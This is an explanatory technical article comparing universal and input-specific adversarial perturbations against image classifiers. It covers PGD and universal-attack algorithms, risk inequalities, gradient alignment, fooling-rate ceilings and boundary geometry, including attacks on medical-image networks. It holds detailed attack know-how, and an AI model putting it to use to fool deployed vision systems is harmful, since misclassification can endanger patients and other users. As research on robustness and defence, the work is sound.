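# Universal and input-specific adversarial perturbations: how their strength compares and how defences use the difference

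## Two kinds of adversarial perturbation and how each is computed

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image's pixel values and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes ("dog", "truck" and so on). An attacker can often change the class the network assigns by shifting the pixels by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice.

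An input-specific perturbation is a pattern of pixel changes computed to fool a network on one photograph, so the attacker computes a new pattern for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on most of the photographs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Class-wise perturbations fall between the two, with one pattern for all inputs of a class.

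Universal perturbations are weaker than input-specific ones, and some defences try to exploit this by steering attackers towards universal ones. Whether this is sound depends a good deal on what "weaker" means.

### Budgets and gradients

An image is a vector x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A perturbation δ is another vector of d numbers, and the attacked image is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size δ may have under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so an ℓ∞ budget of 10 lets every value change by up to 10 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

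Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation's norm to 2,000 in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞. The average image in their validation set has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so either limit is about 4% of the size of the image. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the ℓ∞ limit as a popular choice, written as 10/255 because many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1. The two limits are not equivalent, because a pattern that changes every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit.

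Attackers mostly find a damaging δ by using the model's loss, a number L(x, y) that is small when the model assigns the true class y a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small step δ, the loss rises by roughly the inner product of δ and the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the step that increases this estimate most changes every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method takes this step once.

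### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Papers measure the effect of a perturbation in three ways. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the model assigns to a class the attacker chose. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack.

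Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and one attack then makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. Of the 20 images it already mislabelled, 5 are now labelled correctly by chance, 7 change from one wrong label to another and 8 keep the same label. The label has changed on 62 images, so the fooling rate is 62%. The model is now right on 30 + 5 images, so robust accuracy is 35%, and accuracy has dropped by 45 percentage points. If the attacker's target label was "bird" and the model now assigns it to 40 of the 100 images, the targeted success rate is 40%.

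Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) preferred accuracy to the fooling rate in *Universal Adversarial Training* because a perturbation can raise its fooling rate by accidentally correcting the model's mistakes. However, computing the fooling rate doesn't require the true labels. The targeted rate does not start from zero. In a test set with ten equally common classes, an accurate model assigns about 10% of the images to any given target class before any attack.

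### Fitting a perturbation to one input

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack. The attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative loss. For one image x with true class y and an ℓ∞ budget ε, PGD runs as follows.

1. Pick a random δ within the budget.
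2. Compute the input gradient at the perturbed image x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a step size α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project δ back into the budget, which for ℓ∞ means cutting any entry beyond ±ε back to ±ε. (For ℓ2, the attacker shortens the whole vector to length ε if it has grown too long.)
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

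δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y) ).

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With these settings, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient's sign later flips because other pixels have changed, the value goes back down to 106. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that class.

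PGD searches for the worst perturbation without any guarantee of finding it. The same researchers tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. They used PGD to perturb each training image, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, with the budget at 8 throughout. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better search may lower. It is somewhat reassuring that when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, it reached similar losses with no extreme outliers. They concede that this does not rule out isolated points that are much worse.

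### Computing one perturbation for many inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a universal perturbation v to have a norm within the budget and to change the model's label with at least a stated probability when added to an image x drawn from the data. The probability required for a perturbation to count as universal depends on context and has no natural cutoff.

Their algorithm, presented at a 2017 conference, builds v from small corrections for individual images. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images.

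1. If v already changes the model's label for the current image, leave v alone and take the next image.
2. If it does not, find the smallest extra vector that carries the perturbed image across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes. For this they used DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the nearby boundaries as flat, steps to the closest one and repeats until the label changes.
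3. Add this vector to v and project the sum back into the budget.
4. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the sample. Stop if it exceeds the target, otherwise make another pass.

This works, but it searches for a strong perturbation only indirectly. Each correction is computed for one image, and either the correction or the projection after it can undo the effect of v on an image from earlier in the pass. The correction is the smallest one in ℓ2 even when the budget is in ℓ∞. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. The procedure also stops at the first v that is good enough. Shuffling the sample gives a different v each time. Five runs against one network produced perturbations that looked similar but were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products that never exceeded 0.1.

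The more direct way is to run PGD on the average. Shafahi and colleagues look for the δ that solves

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

They draw a small batch of images, add the current δ to all of them, average the gradients over the batch, take one step and project. Then they draw the next batch and carry on from the same δ. (Strictly this is gradient ascent. In the targeted version the attacker descends on the average loss for the chosen class.)

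Maximising the average cross-entropy loss can produce a perturbation that fools few images, because the loss has no upper limit and one image can dominate the average. Take a batch of ten images and a ten-class model. One candidate perturbation raises the loss on a single image to 40 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, for an average of 4.09. Another raises the loss on all ten to 3, at which the true class has a probability of 5% and every image is misclassified. An attacker who maximises the plain average picks the first and fools only one image. Shafahi and colleagues address this by capping each image's loss. With a cap of 9, which they used in one of their experiments, the first candidate averages 0.99 and the second still averages 3. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) independently proposed the same method, with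 a cap that is reached when the probability of the correct class falls to 0.2.

Changing the method makes a large difference. Shafahi and colleagues ran both algorithms for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet training images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

| Network | Algorithm | Time (seconds) | Accuracy on new images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Per-image corrections | 9,856 | 40.7% |
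| InceptionV1 | Gradient on the average loss | 482 | 19.8% |
| VGG16 | Per-image corrections | 6,076 | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | Gradient on the average loss | 953 | 22.5% |

Ten passes is an arbitrary limit, and the older method might have improved with more, but it had already used 6 to 20 times as much computing time. Zhang and colleagues attribute its slowness to processing one image at a time and to using DeepFool, which is itself slow.

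These figures are a reason for caution when comparing universal and input-specific perturbations. Comparing PGD on single images with the older universal algorithm mixes the strength lost by using one perturbation for all images with the weakness of the older algorithm's search. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, avoid this by computing both kinds with PGD and adding one constraint for universal perturbations, that δ may not depend on the input.

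### What the attacker needs, and when

An input-specific attack cannot begin until the attacker has the input. Each new image needs its own gradient computations, which must keep pace with the camera if the images are live. A universal attacker computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every input. Mummadi and colleagues specify that this attacker has samples from the same distribution as the future inputs, but not the inputs themselves. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation that fooled one network on more than 30% of unseen images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) surveys data-independent methods, which use no images at all.

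Running 20 steps of PGD on each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set takes roughly a million gradient computations. Computing a universal perturbation with ten passes over 5,000 images takes roughly 50,000, and this is done only once. The universal perturbation therefore requires less computation when attacking more than about 2,500 images.

Sometimes an attacker cannot tailor the perturbation to each input, however much computation is available. Mummadi and colleagues cite Li, Schmidt and Kolter's work on a semi-transparent sticker that an attacker puts on a camera, in effect adding the same pattern to every picture it takes. The sticker cannot change with the scene, so its pattern has to be universal.

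All the methods above assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients exactly. With black-box access, the attacker has none of these. One option is then to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that earlier black-box universal attacks worked this way. The perturbation loses some strength when transferred. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD perturbations on an independently trained copy of their hardened network, the original kept an accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they attacked it directly.

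The other black-box method is to query the model itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks*, distinguish two kinds of query attack. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label and need a great many queries. Score-based attacks use the output scores from repeated queries to work out which changes do damage. They regard score-based attacks as the greater practical threat and designed their defence against them.

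That defence rests on the claim that universal perturbations are "less aggressive" than input-specific ones. To test this claim, we need to compare the average damage each kind does on the same inputs, with the same budget and the same model. Of these conditions, equal budget is the one published comparisons most often fail to meet. Shafahi and colleagues note that universal attacks on ImageNet had typically used an ℓ∞ budget of 10, while an input-specific perturbation of size 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably. A universal perturbation with a high fooling rate in one paper may therefore have had five times the budget of an input-specific perturbation that seems equally strong in another.

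## Why a shared perturbation cannot beat fitted ones on average

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for every input can also choose the same one each time. The best input-specific perturbations therefore do at least as much damage as the best universal one. Mummadi and colleagues state this as an inequality between three risks, where a risk is the model's average loss over inputs drawn from the data.

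Let S be the set of perturbations within the budget and E the average over inputs x with their true classes y. The expected risk is the average loss on unperturbed inputs. The universal risk is the average loss when every input gets the same perturbation, chosen from S to make that average as large as possible. The adversarial risk is the average loss when each input gets the perturbation in S that maximizes its own loss.

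ρ_exp = E[ L(x, y) ]

ρ_uni = max over δ in S of E[ L(x + δ, y) ]

ρ_adv = E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

The last two differ only in whether the attacker maximises before or after averaging. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, point out that the universal version is harder to optimise, because the adversarial version splits into a separate problem for each input. The order of the three risks is

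ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv.

The first inequality holds because S contains the zero perturbation, so the maximum in ρ_uni is at least the average loss at δ = 0, which is ρ_exp. For the second, let u be the perturbation that attains the universal risk. Since u is in S, the loss at x + u for any input x is at most the largest loss any δ in S can cause on x. Averaging over all inputs gives ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv.

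This argument holds for each input separately, so u never raises the loss on an image more than the best perturbation for that image does. The first inequality holds only on average, and u may well lower the loss on some inputs. The proof works for any loss. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risks are error rates, so a universal perturbation never needs a smaller budget than input-specific ones to reach a given error rate. A model that withstands all input-specific perturbations of size ε therefore also withstands all universal ones of that size. Shafahi and colleagues make this point when they call the universal attack "a more constrained version of the per-instance attack".

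### Perturbations shared by groups

Between the two extremes, an attacker could split the inputs into groups and use one perturbation per group. The table gives invented losses for four inputs under four candidate perturbations.

| Perturbation | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Q | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
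| R | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 3.25 |
| T | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The expected risk is 1. The best universal perturbation is T, so the universal risk is 4. If A and B must share one perturbation and C and D another, the attacker picks P for the first pair and R for the second. The average loss is then (8 + 4 + 9 + 2)/4 = 5.75. If the attacker can choose a perturbation for each input separately, the average loss is (8 + 7 + 9 + 6)/4 = 7.5.

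Mummadi and colleagues prove the general pattern. Write ρ(s) for the risk when groups of s inputs share a perturbation, and n for the number of inputs in a batch. Then

ρ_adv = ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(n) ≥ ρ_uni.

The proof needs nested groups, meaning that each group of four combines two of the earlier pairs, each group of eight combines two of the earlier fours, and so on. The best perturbation for a group of four can also be used for both of its pairs, so choosing a perturbation separately for each pair cannot lower the total.

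Smaller groups can give the attacker worse results than larger ones if they are not nested inside them. Suppose the attacker has two perturbations, P, which fools only inputs 1 to 4 of a batch, and Q, which fools only inputs 5 to 8. The attacker can fool all eight inputs if they are sorted by type into two groups of four, but only four if they are split into pairs with one input of each type. With random groups, smaller ones do at least as well on average, because a random group of four is also two random pairs.

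The last inequality in the chain compares a batch with the whole distribution, and it holds on average over batches. The perturbation fitted to a batch does at least as much damage on that batch as u does, and u's damage, averaged over batches, equals the universal risk. However, Mummadi and colleagues warn that a perturbation overfits more when it is fitted to a smaller group, and it can easily do less damage than u on new inputs.

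Some overfitting probably remains even with thousands of images. The universal perturbation that Shafahi and colleagues computed for InceptionV1 lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on training images but only about 50 on new ones, although the network started out more accurate on the training images, so its accuracy could drop further on them. In a similar test on another ImageNet network, the attack improved significantly once the number of images exceeded the number of classes.

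Xu and Singh reach the universal risk by a different chain, in which every input keeps its own perturbation but has fewer to choose from. They define a k-common perturbation as one that makes the network misclassify at least k inputs. Let C(k) be the set of all such perturbations within the budget, and E(k) the average loss when each input gets the worst member of C(k) for it. If the best universal perturbation u fools κ inputs, then

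ρ_uni ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1).

Since u belongs to C(κ), the worst member of C(κ) for an input does at least as much damage as u. A perturbation that fools k inputs also fools k − 1, so C(k) lies inside C(k − 1) and the maximum cannot shrink as k decreases. E(1) cannot exceed the adversarial risk, because C(1) lies within the budget. Nobody can compute κ in practice, because that requires either finding u or mapping every input's adversarial region. Xu and Singh settle for k = 2 when they turn the bound into a training method.

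### Where the order gives no guarantee

The inequality applies to the best perturbations in S, which attackers rarely find. Shafahi and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with universal perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, changing only the optimiser. The network's accuracy was 42.56% with plain stochastic gradient ascent and between 13.1% and 13.8% with three other optimisers. The strength of input-specific attacks also depends on how good the search is, so a weak one can reduce accuracy less than a well-optimised universal perturbation.

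This can happen even with an attack that follows the gradient exactly. For example, a one-dimensional input with a budget of 1 might have a loss that rises by 0.1 at δ = +1. In the other direction, the loss dips slightly and then climbs to 2 above its starting value at δ = −1. The one-step method follows the gradient at the starting point to +1 and raises the loss by 0.1. A universal perturbation of −1, which the attacker found because it damages many other inputs, raises the loss on this one by 2. If an experiment shows a universal perturbation beating input-specific ones on the same model with the same budget, the input-specific search has failed to find the best perturbation for at least one input.

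A universal perturbation can also fool more inputs when the input-specific attack maximises cross-entropy rather than the error rate.

The guarantee no longer holds when perturbations are transferred to another model, because the proof compares maxima of the same loss and the attacker has maximised the loss of a substitute model. An input-specific perturbation may exploit details of the substitute that the target model does not share. *Regional Homogeneity* (2019) reports a universal perturbation that beat earlier attacks, including ones fitted to each image, by an average of 14.0% when transferred to nine defended models. However, its perturbations had a structure designed to work against defended models, so the margin cannot be attributed to sharing alone.

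The damage also depends heavily on which model is attacked. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a transformer-based model for tissue images to compute one noise pattern, then added it to the inputs of two convolutional networks. On the same dataset, one network's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and the other's from 83.14% to 20.01%.

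### How large the gap is for small perturbations

In the table of invented losses, T is the best perturbation only for D. For each of the other three inputs, a different perturbation would work better for the attacker. Mummadi and colleagues call this "competition" between data points that pull the perturbation in different directions. For small budgets, the input gradients show how much this competition weakens the shared perturbation.

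Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, work out the input-specific case. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x. A perturbation δ of norm at most ε raises the loss by an estimated g · δ, which can reach at most ε‖g‖\*. Here ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of g, the largest inner product g can have with a vector of norm 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm, and the best δ points along g. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the best δ is the fast gradient sign step. Averaged over N inputs, the estimated rise in loss from the best input-specific perturbations is ε times the mean of the dual norms.

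The same approximation covers a universal perturbation. The average rise is the mean of gᵢ · δ over all inputs, which equals ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the mean gradient. Its largest value is ε‖ḡ‖\*. Dividing the universal rise by the input-specific rise cancels ε and leaves

alignment ratio = ‖ḡ‖\* / mean of ‖gᵢ‖\*.

By the triangle inequality, the norm of a mean is at most the mean of the norms, so the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1. A universal attacker must multiply the budget by the reciprocal of this ratio to raise the average loss as much as fitted perturbations do.

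If three inputs have loss gradients (3, 4), (3, −4) and (5, 0), each gradient has length 5, so input-specific perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of ε raise the average loss by 5ε. The mean gradient is (11/3, 0), so the best universal perturbation is (ε, 0). It raises the three losses by 3ε, 3ε and 5ε, an average of about 3.67ε, which is about 0.73 times the input-specific average. It matches the input-specific perturbation on the third input but is weaker on the first two because it ignores the second coordinate. To reach the same average increase, the universal attacker needs a budget about 1.36 times as large.

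If N gradients are orthogonal and all have length c, their sum has length c√N and their mean has length c/√N. The ratio of the mean's length to c is 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. Gradients can also cancel completely, as (3, 4) and (−3, −4) do, which makes the ratio 0.

These values depend on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ratio reaches 1 only if all the nonzero gradients point the same way. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the ratio is 1 whenever no entry is positive in one gradient and negative in another. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and have a ratio of 0.71 in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ the perturbation (ε, ε) is the best possible for both, so the ratio is 1. The ℓ∞ ratio can also be lower than the ℓ2 ratio. It is 0.58 for the three gradients in the earlier example, because a large entry has opposite signs in the first two.

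The ratio also helps distinguish real competition from a poor search. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) gives an example in which two successive gradients of a universal attack include the entries (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01). If the attacker steps by the sign of each gradient in turn, the second step cancels the first in the first and last entries, so both end up at zero even though changing them would help the attack most.

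If we treat the four entries as whole gradients, the ℓ1 norms are 0.86 and 1.33, with a mean of 1.095. The mean gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.075, so the ratio is 0.98 and the two inputs' gradients hardly conflict. Yet the two sign steps achieve only about 22% of the rise from the best universal perturbation of the same size. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign avoids this shortfall, which is one reason attackers compute universal perturbations on batches.

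Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the decision boundaries near different images had completely uncorrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as a random one. A random perturbation needs a norm of the order of √d times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. The orthogonal case gives the same factor, since the ratio for d orthogonal gradients of equal length is 1/√d. Universal perturbations that work at 4% of the image's norm are therefore evidence that the boundary orientations are correlated across images.

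This argument approximates the loss as linear in δ. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses the same kind of approximation for a network's internal layers, on the grounds that adversarial perturbations are typically very small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, though the first-order term seemed to dominate in their experiments, which concerned input-specific perturbations. For a universal perturbation, the first-order terms can cancel across inputs, and the higher-order terms then matter much more.

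### A linear classifier with two classes

Cancellation of this kind occurs even in a two-class linear classifier, which computes the score w · x + b and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is −y·c·w, where y is the true class (+1 or −1) and c is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. All gradients are therefore parallel to w, but those of the two classes point in opposite directions. If the classes are balanced and the model is equally confident on both, the mean gradient and the alignment ratio are zero.

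A universal perturbation δ adds the same amount, w · δ, to every score, so it can flip inputs from only one class. If that amount is negative, inputs of class +1 may cross the boundary, but inputs of class −1 move further from it. An attacker can avoid this limit by using one perturbation per class. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is −εw/‖w‖ for every input of class +1 and εw/‖w‖ for every input of class −1. These are also the best input-specific perturbations, so sharing a perturbation within each class does not weaken the attack.

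Let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and suppose half of the inputs score 3 and the other half score −3, all correctly classified. With ε = 1, the attacker can move a score by up to 5. Input-specific perturbations turn 3 into −2 and −3 into 2, so every input is misclassified. The best universal perturbation turns 3 into −2 but −3 into −8, so exactly half of the inputs are misclassified.

The average loss starts at 0.05. It rises by 2.08 under input-specific perturbations and by 1.01 under the universal one, nearly half as much, even though the alignment ratio is zero. This is due to the shape of the loss curve. The loss rises sharply for inputs that cross the boundary but barely falls for those that move away from it, because their loss was already close to zero. A low alignment ratio on an undefended model is therefore weak evidence of how well a universal attack will work with a realistic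 budget.

With more than two classes, class-wise perturbations can also be weaker than input-specific ones. A linear classifier then has a weight vector for each class, and the best way to turn class i into class j is to move along wⱼ − wᵢ, whatever the input. But the easiest target class may differ between inputs of the same class. Some dogs lie close to the boundary with "cat" and others close to the boundary with "horse", and a single perturbation for all dogs cannot be the best one for both groups. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) extends the linear attack to deep networks using a linear approximation. Its method has the same limit, because the perturbation cannot depend on the input and so cannot aim at the best target for each one.

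### The ceiling for sending everything to one class

Suppose a universal perturbation makes a model assign every input to the same class. If the correctly classified inputs are spread evenly over K classes, 1/K of them already belong to that class and keep their correct label. The perturbation fools the remaining 1 − 1/K, or fewer if some inputs from other classes also keep their correct label. The maximum is therefore 50% for two classes, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

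For a linear classifier, no universal perturbation can exceed this ceiling, because it adds the same vector of changes to the class scores of every input. At least one class gets the largest increase, and inputs that the model already assigns to that class stay there because no other class's score rises by more.

Deep networks do not obey this rule in general, but their last layer is a linear classifier that acts on features the earlier layers compute. *FG-UAP* (2022) describes an attack that changes these features as much as possible, and finds that its universal perturbation gathers the features of natural images in a new direction. If the features of most images point roughly the same way, the last layer will mostly assign them the same class. Mummadi and colleagues observed this on 200 ImageNet classes, where an untargeted attack made an undefended network give nearly all perturbed images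 the same wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest universal attack by Shafahi and colleagues reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 9.2%. If the network had labelled every image as the same class, its accuracy would have been 10%, because the ten classes are the same size. The attack did slightly better, so it must have made the network misclassify some images from every class.

Tasks with few classes give a clearer test of the ceiling. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked seven network architectures. Because the networks were accurate and the test sets were class-balanced, a perturbation that pushed every image into one class would have a fooling rate close to 1 − 1/K. On retinal scans with four classes, the ℓ∞ perturbations reached fooling rates of 72.3% to 74.9%, just under the ceiling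 of 75%. The ℓ2 perturbations reached 68.8% to 72.8% on six of the networks and 50.3% on the seventh. The architecture they examined most closely assigned most of the perturbed scans to a single disease class.

Their chest X-rays had two classes, normal and pneumonia, with 270 test images of each. Two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, had fooling rates of 49.3% to 50.0%, as expected from the ceiling. The other five had rates between 67.6% and 81.7%. At the highest rate, one pattern changed the label on 441 of the 540 images, which must include at least 171 from each class. This cannot happen with a linear classifier. In a deep network, the effect of a fixed perturbation depends on the image, so one pattern can push images of two classes across the boundary in opposite directions. Even VGG16's lower fooling rate of about 50% means that the network gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis.

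## Why shared directions exist at all: the geometry of decision boundaries

Comparing universal perturbations with random noise gives an idea of how much the decision boundaries near different images have in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on a typical image. Their universal perturbation has a norm of 2,000 and fools it on 85% of images. The smallest input-specific perturbation has a norm equal to the image's distance from the decision boundary. For a typical image this is roughly 50, which is 20,000 divided by √d, where d is the input dimension and √d is about 390 for CaffeNet. The universal perturbation is therefore about ten times smaller than the random noise needed and forty times larger than a perturbation fitted to one image.

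Adding up fitted perturbations is not enough to get the factor of ten. On the same network and at a comparable norm, the universal perturbation fooled far more images than either the sum of the perturbations fitted to a sample of images or a perturbation fitted to one random image.

### The normals to the boundary

To see what the images have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of each image x in the ImageNet validation set. This vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary at x + r(x), so it gives the boundary's orientation near x. They scaled each r(x) to length 1 and used the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix N.

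The singular values of N measure how closely the normals align. The first singular vector is the unit vector whose squared inner products with the normals have the largest sum, and the first singular value is the square root of that sum. Each later singular vector does the same among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. If n normals are all parallel, as in a two-class linear classifier, the first singular value is √n and the rest are zero. If they are orthogonal, every singular value is 1. For 50,000 random unit vectors in CaffeNet's input space, the singular values would fall only from about 1.6 to 0.4.

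The singular values for CaffeNet's normals fell much faster than those for random vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. To test whether this subspace helps an attacker, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm from the whole input space.

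A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A random vector of norm 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction. If the boundary near an image is flat and 50 away, and its normal lies in the subspace, this component is large enough to reach the boundary about 80% of the time. It points the wrong way in half of those cases, which leaves 40%. The close match is partly luck. Distances to the boundary vary, and by the same calculation random noise from the whole space would almost never fool the classifier.

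The calculation does show that singular values ignore signs. Two opposite gradients of equal length give a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, although they cancel when averaged. Fast-falling singular values therefore mean only that the normals share a few axes. For a universal perturbation to fool 85% of images, either most normals must also point the same way along an axis, or the boundary must be within reach in both directions.

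### Flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) prove one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones. Both theorems set the distance from every image to the boundary at 1, so the norm of a universal perturbation equals the ratio of its norm to that of the smallest input-specific perturbation.

The flat theorem makes two assumptions. Near each image x, a vector v changes the label of x + v or of x − v once its component along the normal is long enough to reach a flat boundary. The normals also lie almost entirely in a subspace S of m dimensions, so that the projection of each normal onto S has a length of at least 1 − ξ. The theorem then guarantees a vector v with

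‖v‖ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is 2.718…, such that x + v or x − v has a new label for at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

The proof draws v at random from the vectors in S with this norm. For each image, the probability that v reaches far enough along the normal is at least 1 − δ. On average, a random v therefore works on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, so some v must work on at least that fraction.

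This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it counts an image as fooled if either v or −v fools it, while a universal attacker has to pick one sign for all images.

The bound is also large for networks with many classes. In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals span L − 1 dimensions, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes. With 1,000 classes, m is therefore at least 999, and a guarantee of 85% allows v to be about 350 times as long as the distance to the boundary, even if ξ is zero. That is hardly better than random noise, which must be about 390 times as long as that distance, while the perturbation they found was about 40 times as long. They conclude that the flat model only partly explains the vulnerability.

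### Curved boundaries

Suppose an image is at distance 1 from a decision boundary that curves around it in a circle of radius 50. A step at right angles to the normal would never reach a flat boundary, but it crosses this one after a distance of √(2 · 50 − 1), or about 10, in either direction. If the boundaries near many images curve like this along the same axis, one perturbation along that axis, with either sign, changes the network's prediction for all of them. This holds even if the boundaries' normals are unrelated.

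A boundary that bends towards the image in this way is positively curved. The second theorem assumes that there is a subspace S of m dimensions in which the boundary has a curvature of at least κ. More exactly, this must hold near almost every image, in the plane containing the normal and v, for all but a share β of the directions v in S. The theorem then guarantees a universal perturbation v that fools the classifier on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, with

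‖v‖ ≤ (1/κ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ.

In the theorem's quadratic model, the circle of radius 50 has κ = 0.01, so the second term is 10, the length of the sideways step. The first term accounts for a random v leaning away from the nearest part of the boundary. This lean shrinks as m grows, so extra dimensions help the attacker here, whereas in the flat theorem they make it harder for v to align with each normal.

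The table compares the two bounds for a guarantee of 85%, with ξ and β set to zero and κ set to an invented value of 0.01.

| Dimensions of the subspace (m) | Flat bound | Curved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 82 |
| 100 | 110 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 348 | 17 |

A larger subspace only helps if the boundary stays curved throughout it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on LeNet, a small network they trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two class scores that are equal there. They kept the part of each matrix that lies along the boundary and averaged these parts over the images. The eigenvectors of the averaged matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the boundary curves most on average, and the first m of them span the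 subspace.

They then measured the curvature in random directions from this subspace at boundary points near 1,000 validation images. The average was clearly positive as long as m was small. In random directions from the whole input space, the boundary was nearly flat. The positive average supports the theorem's assumption only loosely, because the boundary could still be flat near many of the images.

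The fooling rates are better evidence. Random vectors from the curved subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The group's earlier algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 training images, whereas the new method used 100. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled LeNet on far fewer images. The earlier algorithm's universal perturbations also lie along strongly curved directions in both LeNet and CaffeNet, although that algorithm never computes curvature.

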